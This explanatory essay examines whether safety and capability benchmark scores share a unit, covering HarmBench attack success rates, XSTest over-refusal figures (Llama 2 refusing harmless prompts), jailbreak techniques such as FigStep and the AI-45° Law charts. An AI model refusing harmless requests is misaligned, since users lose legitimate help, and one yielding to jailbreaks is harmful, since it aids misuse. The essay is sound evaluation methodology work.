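# Can Safety Benchmark Scores and Capability Benchmark Scores Be Meaningfully Compared?

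## How safety and capability benchmarks produce a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each a question, prompt or task, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark similarly, as a dataset paired with a scoring metric.

Developers and outside researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with two broad families of benchmarks. Capability benchmarks measure how well a model can do something, such as answer medical questions or write code. Safety benchmarks test for harmful behavior, such as helping a stranger write a scam email. Both usually produce a number between 0 and 100, and the two numbers often appear side by side. Whether a score of 90 for capability and 70 for safety means that safety lags depends on what each number counts.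 The simplest way to find out is to follow one item of each kind from the prompt to the final percentage.

### A question with an answer key

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is one of the best-known capability benchmarks. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold selected knowledge, describes it as roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. A question of this type might be "Which organ produces insulin?", with the liver, pancreas, spleen and kidney as options A to D. The tester sends the model the question and tells it to reply with a letter. A short program compares the reply with the answer key and records 1 for B and 0 for anything else. A model with 10,500 right answers out of 14,000 scores 75%.

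Nobody has to decide for each reply whether "pancreas" is correct, but the tester still has other choices to make. *ICCU* pools the questions from all subjects, so subjects with more questions count for more. Averaging the 57 subject scores would weight the subjects equally and probably produce a slightly different total. The choice of prompt also matters. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists developers' non-standard prompting among the reasons published MMLU scores are hard to compare.

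### A request and a judge

A safety item usually has no such key. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five safety benchmarks into one suite. One of them, HarmBench, includes requests such as writing a persuasive email that will get a named woman to click on a link. The desired reply is a refusal. Because refusals can be worded in endless ways, the suite needs a judge, meaning a rule, program or language model that decides whether an answer counts as safe. HELM Safety uses two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the suite, both judges apply a five-point rubric, and the item's score is the average of their marks, with 1 the best possible.

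Suppose the model declines to write the email but adds a few general remarks on why such emails work. One judge gives the top mark, 1, and the other gives the next mark down, which is 0.75 if the marks are evenly spaced, so the item scores 0.875. Stewart and colleagues needed plain passes and fails for their statistics, so they counted an item as passed only if both judges gave the top mark. Under their rule, the reply scores 0. In *ReSI* (2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks, a judge rates replies on a five-point scale, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. A rule of that kind would treat the same reply as entirely safe and score it 1.

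Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% use binary outcomes, such as pass or fail, as their main or only measure. Judge models can also leave answers ungraded. When Kaiyom and colleagues tested candidate judges on one model's HarmBench answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of them, largely because it refused to grade harmful text.

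Averaging the item scores gives a score for each benchmark, and averaging the five benchmark scores gives the HELM Safety score. The second average can hide a low score on one benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces figures in which xAI's Grok-4 scores 0.40 on HarmBench and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other four benchmarks, for an overall score of 0.84.

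The averaging also sets weights that nobody may have intended. HarmBench has 400 text requests and another member of the suite, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100, yet each supplies a fifth of the total, so one SimpleSafetyTests request weighs as much as four from HarmBench. For Grok-4, the average of the two benchmark scores is 0.66. Pooling the 500 requests gives about 0.50. (HELM, the software behind the suite, went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, but researchers still work with its data.)

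### What "safety" benchmarks test

Refusal of harmful requests is the most straightforward case. SimpleSafetyTests consists of blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and a model scores well by declining them. AIMS's catalogue entry for the benchmark, *SimpleSafetyTests*, lists it as saturated, meaning that nearly all models score near the maximum.

Over-refusal is the opposite fault, refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about how to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model that refuses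 everything would be perfectly harmless but useless. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends this kind of benchmark to conversations of several turns.

Resistance to attack is what HarmBench was built for. Here someone, or some program, actively tries to get round the model's refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate (ASR) for a harmful behaviour *y* as

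$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where the *x*ᵢ are *N* attempts, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply to an attempt, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Thirty successes in 200 attempts make an ASR of 15%.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the model and the attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues added machine-generated attack text to the HarmBench requests, the scores of nine models fell by about 26% on average, and Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 0.913 to 0.625. The ASR also depends on how the tester records and scores replies. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which the tester cuts off the reply could change the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods. One of the tests in *ReSI* lets the attacker try up to ten plans and keeps only the worst reply, so a single lapse can determine the result.

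Truthfulness benchmarks test for false statements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes MASK as a test of how easily a model can be pressured into giving deliberately false answers.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests models for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presents four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that border on dangerous material. Answers are marked against a key, as in MMLU, but a right answer counts against the model. According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one that scores high is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to put the knowledge together.

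Finally, some benchmarks test how a model behaves as an agent, using tools such as web search and email to carry out a task in several steps. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and provides imitation tools for the agent to use. A rubric gives partial credit for each step towards the harmful goal, and a separate judge records refusals.

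### Which way is up

Some safety scores rise as models get safer, and others fall. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, an average over six tests that include MASK, runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. On HELM Safety, higher is safer. Comparing safety with capability therefore starts with converting the scores so that higher is always better. For example, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) replaced the share of successful attacks with the share of failed ones.

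| Benchmark | Raw number | Turned so that higher is safer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Average mark from the judges, 1 is best | No change |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Share refused, fully or partly | Share fully answered |
| HarmBench | Attack success rate | 1 minus the rate |
| WMDP | Share of questions right | 1 minus the share |
| AgentHarm | Average credit for harmful steps | 1 minus the average |

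Reversing a score changes only its direction. It does not make a point on one benchmark the same unit as a point on another.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is a systematic tendency in behaviour. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do.

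More of a capability does not hurt, but too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third. Only a model between them takes the second, which has the highest average payoff. The same is true of refusal on XSTest, where a model can fail by refusing too little or too much.

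MMLU mainly tests capability, while safety scores reflect a mixture of capability and tendency. WMDP measures what a model knows, regardless of what it would do with that knowledge. Refusal tests are meant to measure how a model tends to behave, but they often count inability as good behaviour. The judge in *RAS* (2026), for example, is instructed to give a 0 both to a refusal and to a reply too poor to help. Distinguishing unwillingness from inability takes extra evidence. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, provides some for the small model Gemma-2B. The model refused between 63% and 92% of requests, depending on the attack, and gave detailed answers when an attack succeeded, so its low harm scores came mostly from refusing. AgentHarm pairs each malicious task with a harmless counterpart for the same reason. If an agent can't report a lost passport, its failure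 to order a fake one isn't evidence that it is safe.

### Comparing models by rank

Researchers often ask whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. They usually check with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models' scores. Here are four invented models, with both scores adjusted so that higher is better.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference in rank, squared |
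|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 75 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is a model's difference in rank. The squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. A value of 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order, and −1 that one order is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues use this measure between a general capability score and each safety benchmark, and call the result the capabilities correlation.

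With so few models, changing one score can change ρ a lot. If D's safety score were 60 instead of 75, ρ would rise from 0.4 to 1. This happens with real data too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that the rank correlation between two measures of agent safety was −0.64 across seven models and +0.02 across eighteen.

### Five statements that are easy to confuse

The same table can support or contradict several claims that sound alike.

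- *This model scores lower on safety than on capability.* That is true of A, by 10 points, and of B, by 5. The difference, capability minus safety, is the gap. It is false of C and D.
- *This model ranks lower on safety than on capability.* That is true of B and C. C has the higher number on safety and still drops a place, while A has the lower number and comes first on both. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter contains a real case: Google's Gemini 3 Pro led its capability rankings and came ninth on the Risk Index.
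- *Its safety score rose more slowly.* The table cannot settle this, because it takes two dates. If A's predecessor had 60 for capability and 40 for safety, A gained 30 points on the first and 40 on the second. Its safety score rose faster and is still the lower of the two.
- *The two scores correlate across models.* This describes the group and no single member of it. Take 30 points off every safety score and all four models have a positive gap, yet ρ is still 0.4.
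- *It is not safe enough for what it can do.* This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a model could deserve it with any of the scores above. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-2, an early and weak language model, with GPT-5, which they say may count as worse on safety because it can produce harmful material, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 cannot. The same refusal rate would leave much more at stake in GPT-5. To defend the claim, someone has to say how much harm the model could do when it fails and how often it may fail, and neither figure comes from subtracting one score from the other.

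## Charts that put safety and capability together, and the argument they rest on

Researchers still compare the two scores, often by plotting capability against safety and treating a model's position on the chart as a sign of balance or imbalance. One influential version of this chart began as a drawing with no data.

### The 45-degree line

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that AI capability and safety should ideally improve "at the same rate". This law is a recommendation, not a pattern found in data. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, it is a line rising at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues allow some room on either side of the line, but they believe that AI today is well below it, a condition they call "crippled AI".

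The dangerous part of the drawing is the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues place "red lines" there, meaning outcomes that could be catastrophic and irreversible. They take five from the International Dialogues on AI Safety: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A "yellow line" serves as a warning before a system reaches them.

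Neither axis has a scale. Among the evidence that safety lags, Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to fix weaknesses only after finding them, and that people can remove the watermarks meant to identify AI-generated content. These may be good reasons to worry, but they can't be used to place any model on the chart.

Once the axes have numbers, "at the same rate" and "on the line" are different requirements, since two scores can rise equally fast and stay 30 points apart. The yellow line adds a further complication. According to Yang and colleagues, models whose capabilities stay below the warning threshold need only basic testing. That threshold depends on capability alone, so it would be a vertical line on the chart.

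### From a drawing to a scatter plot

*SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) plots safety and capability benchmark scores on the two axes of a chart. The researchers were mainly concerned that models may have seen published test items during training, so their software rewrites the items, for instance by swapping words or moving a question's text into a picture. They used it to test 17 models that accept both text and images.

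The safety scores came from two benchmarks. MLLMGuard contains adversarial prompts, and its "perfect answer rate" is the share of replies that are safe and responsible. VLSBench counts a reply as safe if the model refuses or gives a warning. The capability scores were the shares of correct answers on MMVet and MMBench. Wang and colleagues averaged the two safety scores for each model, giving more weight to the larger dataset, and did the same for capability. They then plotted the pairs as a picture of balance under the AI-45° Law. These are the scores of three of the models on the rewritten items, in percent:

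| Model | MLLMGuard, perfect answers | VLSBench, safe replies | MMVet | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.9 | 44.3 | 63.5 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 29.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 52.8 | 67.5 | 81.8 |

Wang and colleagues single out Gemini 2.5 Pro for its "excellent balance". But Claude 4 Sonnet scores higher than Gemini on both safety benchmarks and lower on both capability benchmarks, so on these figures it is closer to the diagonal under any weighting of the datasets. "Balance" therefore can't mean a small gap, and seems to mean something more like doing fairly well on both axes. How GPT-4o compares with Claude on safety also depends on the benchmark, since it scores less than half as high as Claude on the first and higher than Claude on the second. MLLMGuard also offers a second measure, the "attack success degree", and using it instead (reversed so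 that higher is safer) would raise every model's MLLMGuard score.

A companion plot shows how far scores fell when the software rewrote the items. Safety scores mostly fell further, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that safety is less robust. For example, InternVL-3-78B's score for perfect answers on MLLMGuard fell from 39.0 to 21.4, while its MMVet score fell only from 81.3 to 78.6. But Wang and colleagues chose the rewriting methods for their effect on a safety benchmark. They tried many, picked the two with the strongest effect, and then used the same two on the capability benchmarks. One of them, FigStep, is a known jailbreaking trick. Methods chosen this way will probably lower safety scores more than capability scores.

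*SDEval* also makes the diagonal a stricter target. Wang and colleagues write that in the long run development should be neither below nor above 45 degrees, because too much emphasis on safety would hold back progress and industrial use.

### The Shanghai risk report

The most detailed charts are in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which cites the AI-45° Law as its guide. It covers 18 models and seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication.

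Its method for scoring capability starts by rescaling each benchmark:

$$s^{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here *s* is a model's original score, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest scores among the models tested. The worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. A model that scores 80% gets 0.8 on a benchmark where scores run from 40% to 90%, and so does a model that scores 48% on a benchmark where they run from 0% to 60%. Adding a model that beats the current best would lower every other normalized score above 0, even though the original scores stayed the same.

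One pair of charts deals with hazardous biological knowledge. In the first chart, the safety score is a plain average of four parts:

$$\text{safety} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(1-a_1) + (1-a_2) + r_1 + r_2\big]$$

The *a* terms are the shares of questions a model gets right on the biology part of WMDP and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic. The *r* terms are the shares of dangerous requests it refuses on HarmfulQA and SOSBench. A model can therefore raise its safety score by refusing more requests or by answering fewer questions correctly. The last two columns below show the results of the full formula and of the refusal part alone for four of the models.

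| Model | WMDP biology, right | Protein toxicity, right | HarmfulQA, refused | SOSBench, refused | Safety score | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 48.0% | 100% | 74.0% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 87.1% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 95.6% | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 91.0% | 100% | 74.8% | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 83.4% | 86.4% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 0.21 | 0.27 |

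Llama 3.1 8B and o4-mini refuse almost equally often, but Llama's safety score is 0.15 higher because it answers fewer biology questions correctly. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every dangerous request would score 0.5, so a model with very high knowledge accuracy cannot get a high safety score.

One reason to count hazardous knowledge against a model is that attackers can get round its refusals, and anyone who downloads its weights can try to train the refusals away. But a score that counts this knowledge will tend to fall as models learn more biology, even if they refuse harmful requests just as reliably. Shanghai AI Lab says the first chart shows a concerning pattern, in which the most capable models often have lower safety scores. The second chart uses the same safety tests on the same models, but plots hazardous knowledge on one axis and refusals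 on the other. The most knowledgeable models differ widely in how often they refuse, and the lab concludes that knowledge and refusal may be independent.

In a chart on laboratory protocols, the safety score is the average error rate on two tests of spotting and fixing mistakes in biological procedures. Qwen 2.5 7B scores about 0.86 for safety because it usually gets the answer wrong, and o4-mini scores about 0.45. The downward slope, which Shanghai AI Lab sees as a possible trade-off between capability and safety, is to be expected because the horizontal axis measures one ability and the vertical axis measures errors on a closely related one.

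Shanghai AI Lab, however, decides how worrying a model is by sorting it into a green, yellow or red zone, partly using fixed thresholds. It doesn't rely on distance from a diagonal. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, a safety score below 0.6 would trigger an early warning, but no model scored that low.

The newer version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) covers five risk areas and adds ways to reduce the risks.

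### Putting different tests on a scale from 0 to 1

Many comparisons use results published by others, so their scores also reflect differences between testers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and presents a table of ten models with seven indicators. One indicator is capability, and the others include resistance to a single attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, and developer transparency. Each indicator runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

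Ulurmak and Kurban are unusually frank about the limits of such a table. They warn that normalisation "does not make the underlying protocols equivalent", and they mark 13 of the 70 entries as estimates. A second table traces the sources of the values and classes 27 entries as indirect. Only two of the ten values for 100 attempts had been published directly.

The gap in the table also depends heavily on which safety indicator is used. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.91 for capability, 0.95 for resisting one attempt and 0.37 for resisting 100. Its gap is −0.04 with the first safety indicator, which makes it look slightly safer than it is capable, and 0.54 with the second, which makes it look far less safe. The sign changes in the same way for GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2. Capability scores vary much less between models than several of the safety scores, but Ulurmak and Kurban say that this doesn't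 establish a relationship between capability and safety. They recommend reporting capability, resistance to attack and developers' disclosure separately.

### Monitoring platforms and leaderboards

Concordia AI, which carried out the biological and chemical tests for the Shanghai report, also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. Its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four areas of risk. Over the previous year, the highest risk index recorded had risen by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

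Concordia AI also identifies a "risk Pareto frontier", the set of models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. For example, three invented models might have capability and safety scores of 90 and 40, 80 and 30, and 70 and 50. The first two are on the frontier. The third is not, because the first is both more capable and less safe. Doubling every safety score would not change the frontier, which depends only on how the models rank on each score, but it would shrink the gap between the first model's capability and safety scores from 50 points to 10.

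The Center for AI Safety reports the two kinds of score separately. Its AI Dashboard has three leaderboards, for text, vision and risk, and the Center itself runs the same tests on every model. When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Risk Index, at 33.6, and averaged second place on the two capability leaderboards. Readers can see that the model did well on both safety and capability without having to judge how 33.6 compares with a capability score. The Risk Index itself, though, averages tests as different as overconfidence on academic questions and harmful actions in text-based adventure games.

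Researchers also talk about imbalance when they have no capability axis. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "severe imbalance between development and safety", meaning that rules, safeguards and emergency plans are not keeping up with AI. It ranks 18 models on safety alone. The warning may be right, but it is about institutions, so a model's benchmark scores could not confirm or refute it.

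### The case for one chart

Few people outside the field will read a table with 18 models and a dozen benchmarks. A chart lets officials and journalists see at a glance which models are both powerful and poorly protected, and makes it harder for developers to advertise capability without mentioning safety.

A chart can also make a real shortfall easy to find. In the Shanghai chart with separate axes for knowledge and refusals, several Qwen models are in the bottom right-hand corner, where knowledge is high and refusals are few. Qwen3 32B, in reasoning mode, is a reason for concern because it got 83.4% on the biology part of WMDP, where human experts got 60.5%, but refused only 19% of the dangerous requests on SOSBench.

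The concern, though, is that the model has a lot of knowledge about dangerous biology and usually doesn't refuse requests for help. Subtracting 19 from 83.4 adds nothing to these two facts. If the refusal test had been easier and the model had refused 60% of requests, the gap would be much smaller, but the model might be just as dangerous.

### Six premises between a gap and an imbalance

Suppose a model scores 90 for capability and 70 for safety, and someone concludes that its development is unbalanced. This argument depends on six premises.

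1. *Points on both scales are the same unit.* If they are not, taking 70 from 90 is like taking a temperature from a weight.
2. *The tests are equally hard, or someone has corrected for the difference.* A class may average 90% on an easy spelling test and 70% on a hard arithmetic test without being better at spelling.
3. *No limit squeezes either score.* A model can't get more than 100%, for example, so a test that it has nearly mastered will hardly register any further progress.
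4. *The safety score measures one attribute.* If it averages refusals, honesty and privacy, two models with a score of 70 may have little in common.
5. *That attribute is distinct from capability.* In the Shanghai chart on laboratory protocols it isn't, since "safety" there is a lack of skill.
6. *Equal scores are what balance requires.* Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to explain why a capability of 90 calls for a safety of 90, and not 70 or 99.

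The first five premises concern measurement. If they hold, the two scores show that the model has less safety than capability. The sixth turns that finding into a criticism. No benchmark can establish this premise, because it depends on what people want from the model and how much risk they will accept.

People who publish these charts rarely state these premises. Ulurmak and Kurban come closest, in a related discussion of the gap between a benchmark score and the competence it is supposed to measure. They say that such a difference is meaningful only on "a defensible common scale".

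If a premise is false, the gap is no longer evidence that the model is dangerous. The model might still be dangerous, though, and safety might still be falling behind. Many weaker conclusions would also still hold, because they need only some of the premises or none.

| Conclusion | Premises needed |
|---|---|
| The model scored 90 on this capability test and 70 on this safety test | None |
| Model A scored higher than model B on this safety test | None |
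| Model A is safer than model B | 3, 4 and 5 |
| The model ranks lower for safety than for capability | 3, 4 and 5 |
| The new version is more capable and less safe than the old one | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Safety is improving more slowly than capability | 1 to 5 |
| The model has less safety than capability | 1 to 5 |
| The model's development is unbalanced | 1 to 6 |

The three conclusions in the middle of the table don't need the first two premises because they compare safety scores only with other safety scores, and capability scores only with other capability scores. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for capability and ninth on the Risk Index. Each rank came from comparing it with other models on the same tests, so it didn't matter whether the risk tests were harder than the capability tests. Tong and colleagues compare two versions of a model, reporting that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant tuned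 for long reasoning, was more vulnerable than the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 on several safety measures.

These comparisons still need the third premise, because if nearly all models score close to the maximum, their order may be due to chance. The fifth premise also matters. Under the first Shanghai formula, Llama 3.1 8B scores as safer than o4-mini, although the two refuse at almost the same rate.

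The AI-45° Law in its original wording requires more assumptions than these comparisons do. To say that safety is improving more slowly than capability, one has to compare a 10-point gain on one scale with a 10-point gain on the other, which depends on the first two premises. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.6 on CyBench, doesn't depend on those premises or the sixth, but it does require an argument that models below the threshold are dangerous enough to justify a warning.

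## Whether points on two benchmarks are the same unit

A 20-point gap between a capability score and a safety score measures an amount only if points on the two benchmarks are the same size. Psychologists argued about a similar problem long before chatbots existed, because they also turn answers into numbers and do arithmetic with them.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether scientists could measure human sensation. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they had different ideas of what measurement is. The psychologist Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by defining measurement very loosely, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorting scales by how freely someone could change the numbers without losing information. A change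 that loses no information is called an admissible transformation.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any swap of one label for another | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
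| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

Temperature shows how the test works. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Whether one day is twice as warm as another therefore depends on the scale. The claim that a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30 holds on both scales, because the Fahrenheit readings are 50, 68 and 86, which are 18 degrees apart.

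Stevens used this test to decide which statistics suit which scales. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain that under his rule a statement based on the analysis should stay true, or stay false, under every admissible transformation. Measurement theorists call a statement that passes this test "meaningful" in a narrow technical sense, so a statement that fails may still make sense in ordinary English.

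### "Safety 60, capability 80"

Suppose a model scores 60 for safety and 80 for capability, and someone concludes that it has less safety than capability. An admissible transformation of the safety score can reverse that conclusion.

| If the safety scale is | Someone may | 60 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Replace each score *s* with 100 × ∛(*s*/100) | 84 |
| Interval | Add 30 to every score | 90 |
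| Ratio | Double every score | 120 |

In each case safety overtakes capability, though the model hasn't changed. The cube root leaves 0 and 100 in place, so the new scores would look just as natural on a chart.

The last row may be the most surprising, since ratio scales are the strongest of the four. But a stronger scale doesn't help when the two scores are on separate scales. A child who weighs 30 kilograms and is 50 inches tall has a "gap" of 20 in favor of height. If a nurse weighs the child in pounds, the weight becomes 66 and the gap favors weight. This can't happen with two rooms at 60 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit, because converting one reading to Celsius means converting the other too, and the second room is still warmer, at 27 degrees against 16. Two scores have a common unit when a change to one scale forces the same change on the other.

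It is partly right to say that both benchmarks have the same unit, the percent. A percentage is a count divided by a total, so adding 30 to it would misstate the share. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) uses percentages as an example of data that fit none of Stevens's four types, because percentages have fixed limits at both ends. If a model refuses 60% of the requests in one benchmark and answers 80% of the questions in another, the second share is larger.

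Comparing percentages on two benchmarks compares results on two sets of items, but people who chart the balance between safety and capability want to compare those properties themselves. One percentage point on MMLU is about 140 exam questions, while one point on HarmBench is four harmful requests. Scoring both as percentages gives them the same range but doesn't make a point on one equal to a point on the other, just as a phone battery at 80% doesn't hold more energy than a car's fuel tank at 60%.

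### Equal steps on a single benchmark

Even a single benchmark may not have steps of equal size. Showing that a scale is an interval scale requires a procedure for comparing differences. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, gives the example of a mercury thermometer. A ruler can measure how far the mercury moves between the freezer and the fridge, and between the fridge and the living room. If mercury expands evenly, equal movements are equal changes in temperature. Williams also points out that adding up many ordinal answers doesn't provide such a procedure. A benchmark with 1,000 items gives finer scores than one with 10, but its steps aren't necessarily more even.

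Attack success rates are a good test case because there are two natural ways to express them: as a percentage, or as the average number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, an attacker needs five attempts on average.

| Safety score (100 minus the attack success rate) | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.25 |
| 80 | 5 |
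| 90 | 10 |

Raising a safety score from 10 to 20 and raising it from 80 to 90 are both ten-point gains, but the first hardly delays an attacker while the second doubles the attacker's work. Points and attacker effort are both valid ways to measure the gain. Velleman and Wilkinson cite a similar case from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who noted that one can record a process by its duration or its speed, and that the two can give quite different statistical results.

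The choice of unit can also change which model has the better average. Suppose Model P resists 50% of attempts with one kind of attack and 90% with another, for an average of 70%, while Model Q resists 72% of both. Q has the higher average. But if we measure how many attempts an attacker needs on average to succeed, P ranks higher, because it takes 2 attempts with the first kind of attack and 10 with the second, an average of 6, while Q takes about 3.6 with each. Most overall safety scores are averages of this kind.

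### Four gaps for GPT-4o

The gap between a model's safety and capability scores can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues, who plotted safety against capability for 17 models, also report the scores from before they rewrote the test items. On the original MLLMGuard prompts, GPT-4o had a perfect-answer rate of 40.4% and an attack success degree of 29.2, which becomes 70.8 when subtracted from 100. Its capability scores were 68.8 on MMVet and 83.4 on MMBench. Across the four possible pairings, its safety score ranges from 2.0 points above its capability score to 43.0 points below it.

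| Safety measure | MMVet, 68.8 | MMBench, 83.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-answer rate, 40.4 | 28.4 | 43.0 |
| 100 minus attack success degree, 70.8 | −2.0 | 12.6 |

GPT-4o's safety score is therefore 43 points below its capability score or 2 points above it, depending on which measures are compared. Capability is higher for all 17 models if one compares the perfect-answer rate with MMBench, but safety is higher for 10 of them if one compares the attack success degree with MMVet.

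The attack success degree must measure how harmful replies are, because Wang and colleagues mark lower values as better and treat a rise as a loss of safety, even though they describe it as the extent to which replies are harmless. Subtracting it from 100 is then the right way to reverse it, provided that 100 is the worst possible result.

Scores on individual topics suggest why the two safety measures differ so much. On the rewritten truthfulness prompts, GPT-4o scores 74.6 by the perfect-answer rate and 73.0 by the reversed degree, but on the legality prompts it scores 3.8 and 64.2. Most of its legality replies were probably flawed without being very harmful. Such replies get no credit under the perfect-answer rate, which counts only safe and responsible replies, but they get much of the credit under a measure of degree.

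The two measures disagree partly about which models are safer. GPT-4o ranks sixth of the 17 models by the perfect-answer rate and fourth by the attack success degree. But this two-place difference is small compared with the 30-point difference in its score, which determines whether GPT-4o looks unbalanced.

### Does a shared rubric supply a shared unit?

So far the safety and capability scores have come from different tests. It is a harder case when the same judge marks the same replies for both. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for help from fictional people in severely restricted circumstances, such as a migrant worker whose employer is holding her passport. A language model marked each reply from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, with higher always better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 4.17 for Capability and 3.08 for Harm, a difference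 of 1.09, which the paper reports as the widest of any model.

Iranmanesh and colleagues use "capability" in the economist Amartya Sen's sense of something a person is really able to do, and they give a high mark when the user could actually carry out the advice. The mark therefore describes the advice rather than the model's general ability. The case is still useful because its two scores come about as close to a common scale as a benchmark is likely to get. Both run from 1 to 5 with written descriptions for each level, and the judge labels failures in the same terms. A critical failure limits a score to 2, a moderate one to 3 and a minor one to 4.

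But the judge scores Capability and Harm in separate runs and by different standards. For Capability, it first lists what the user's message reveals, so that a model doesn't lose marks for missing facts that weren't available to it. For Harm, it treats the full background as given, since bad advice can endanger someone whether or not the danger was foreseeable. A reply can therefore lose marks on Harm for a mistake that doesn't count against it on Capability. Harm also has special limits, such as a maximum physical harm score of 2 for a reply that recommends a dangerous institution and presents it as safe.

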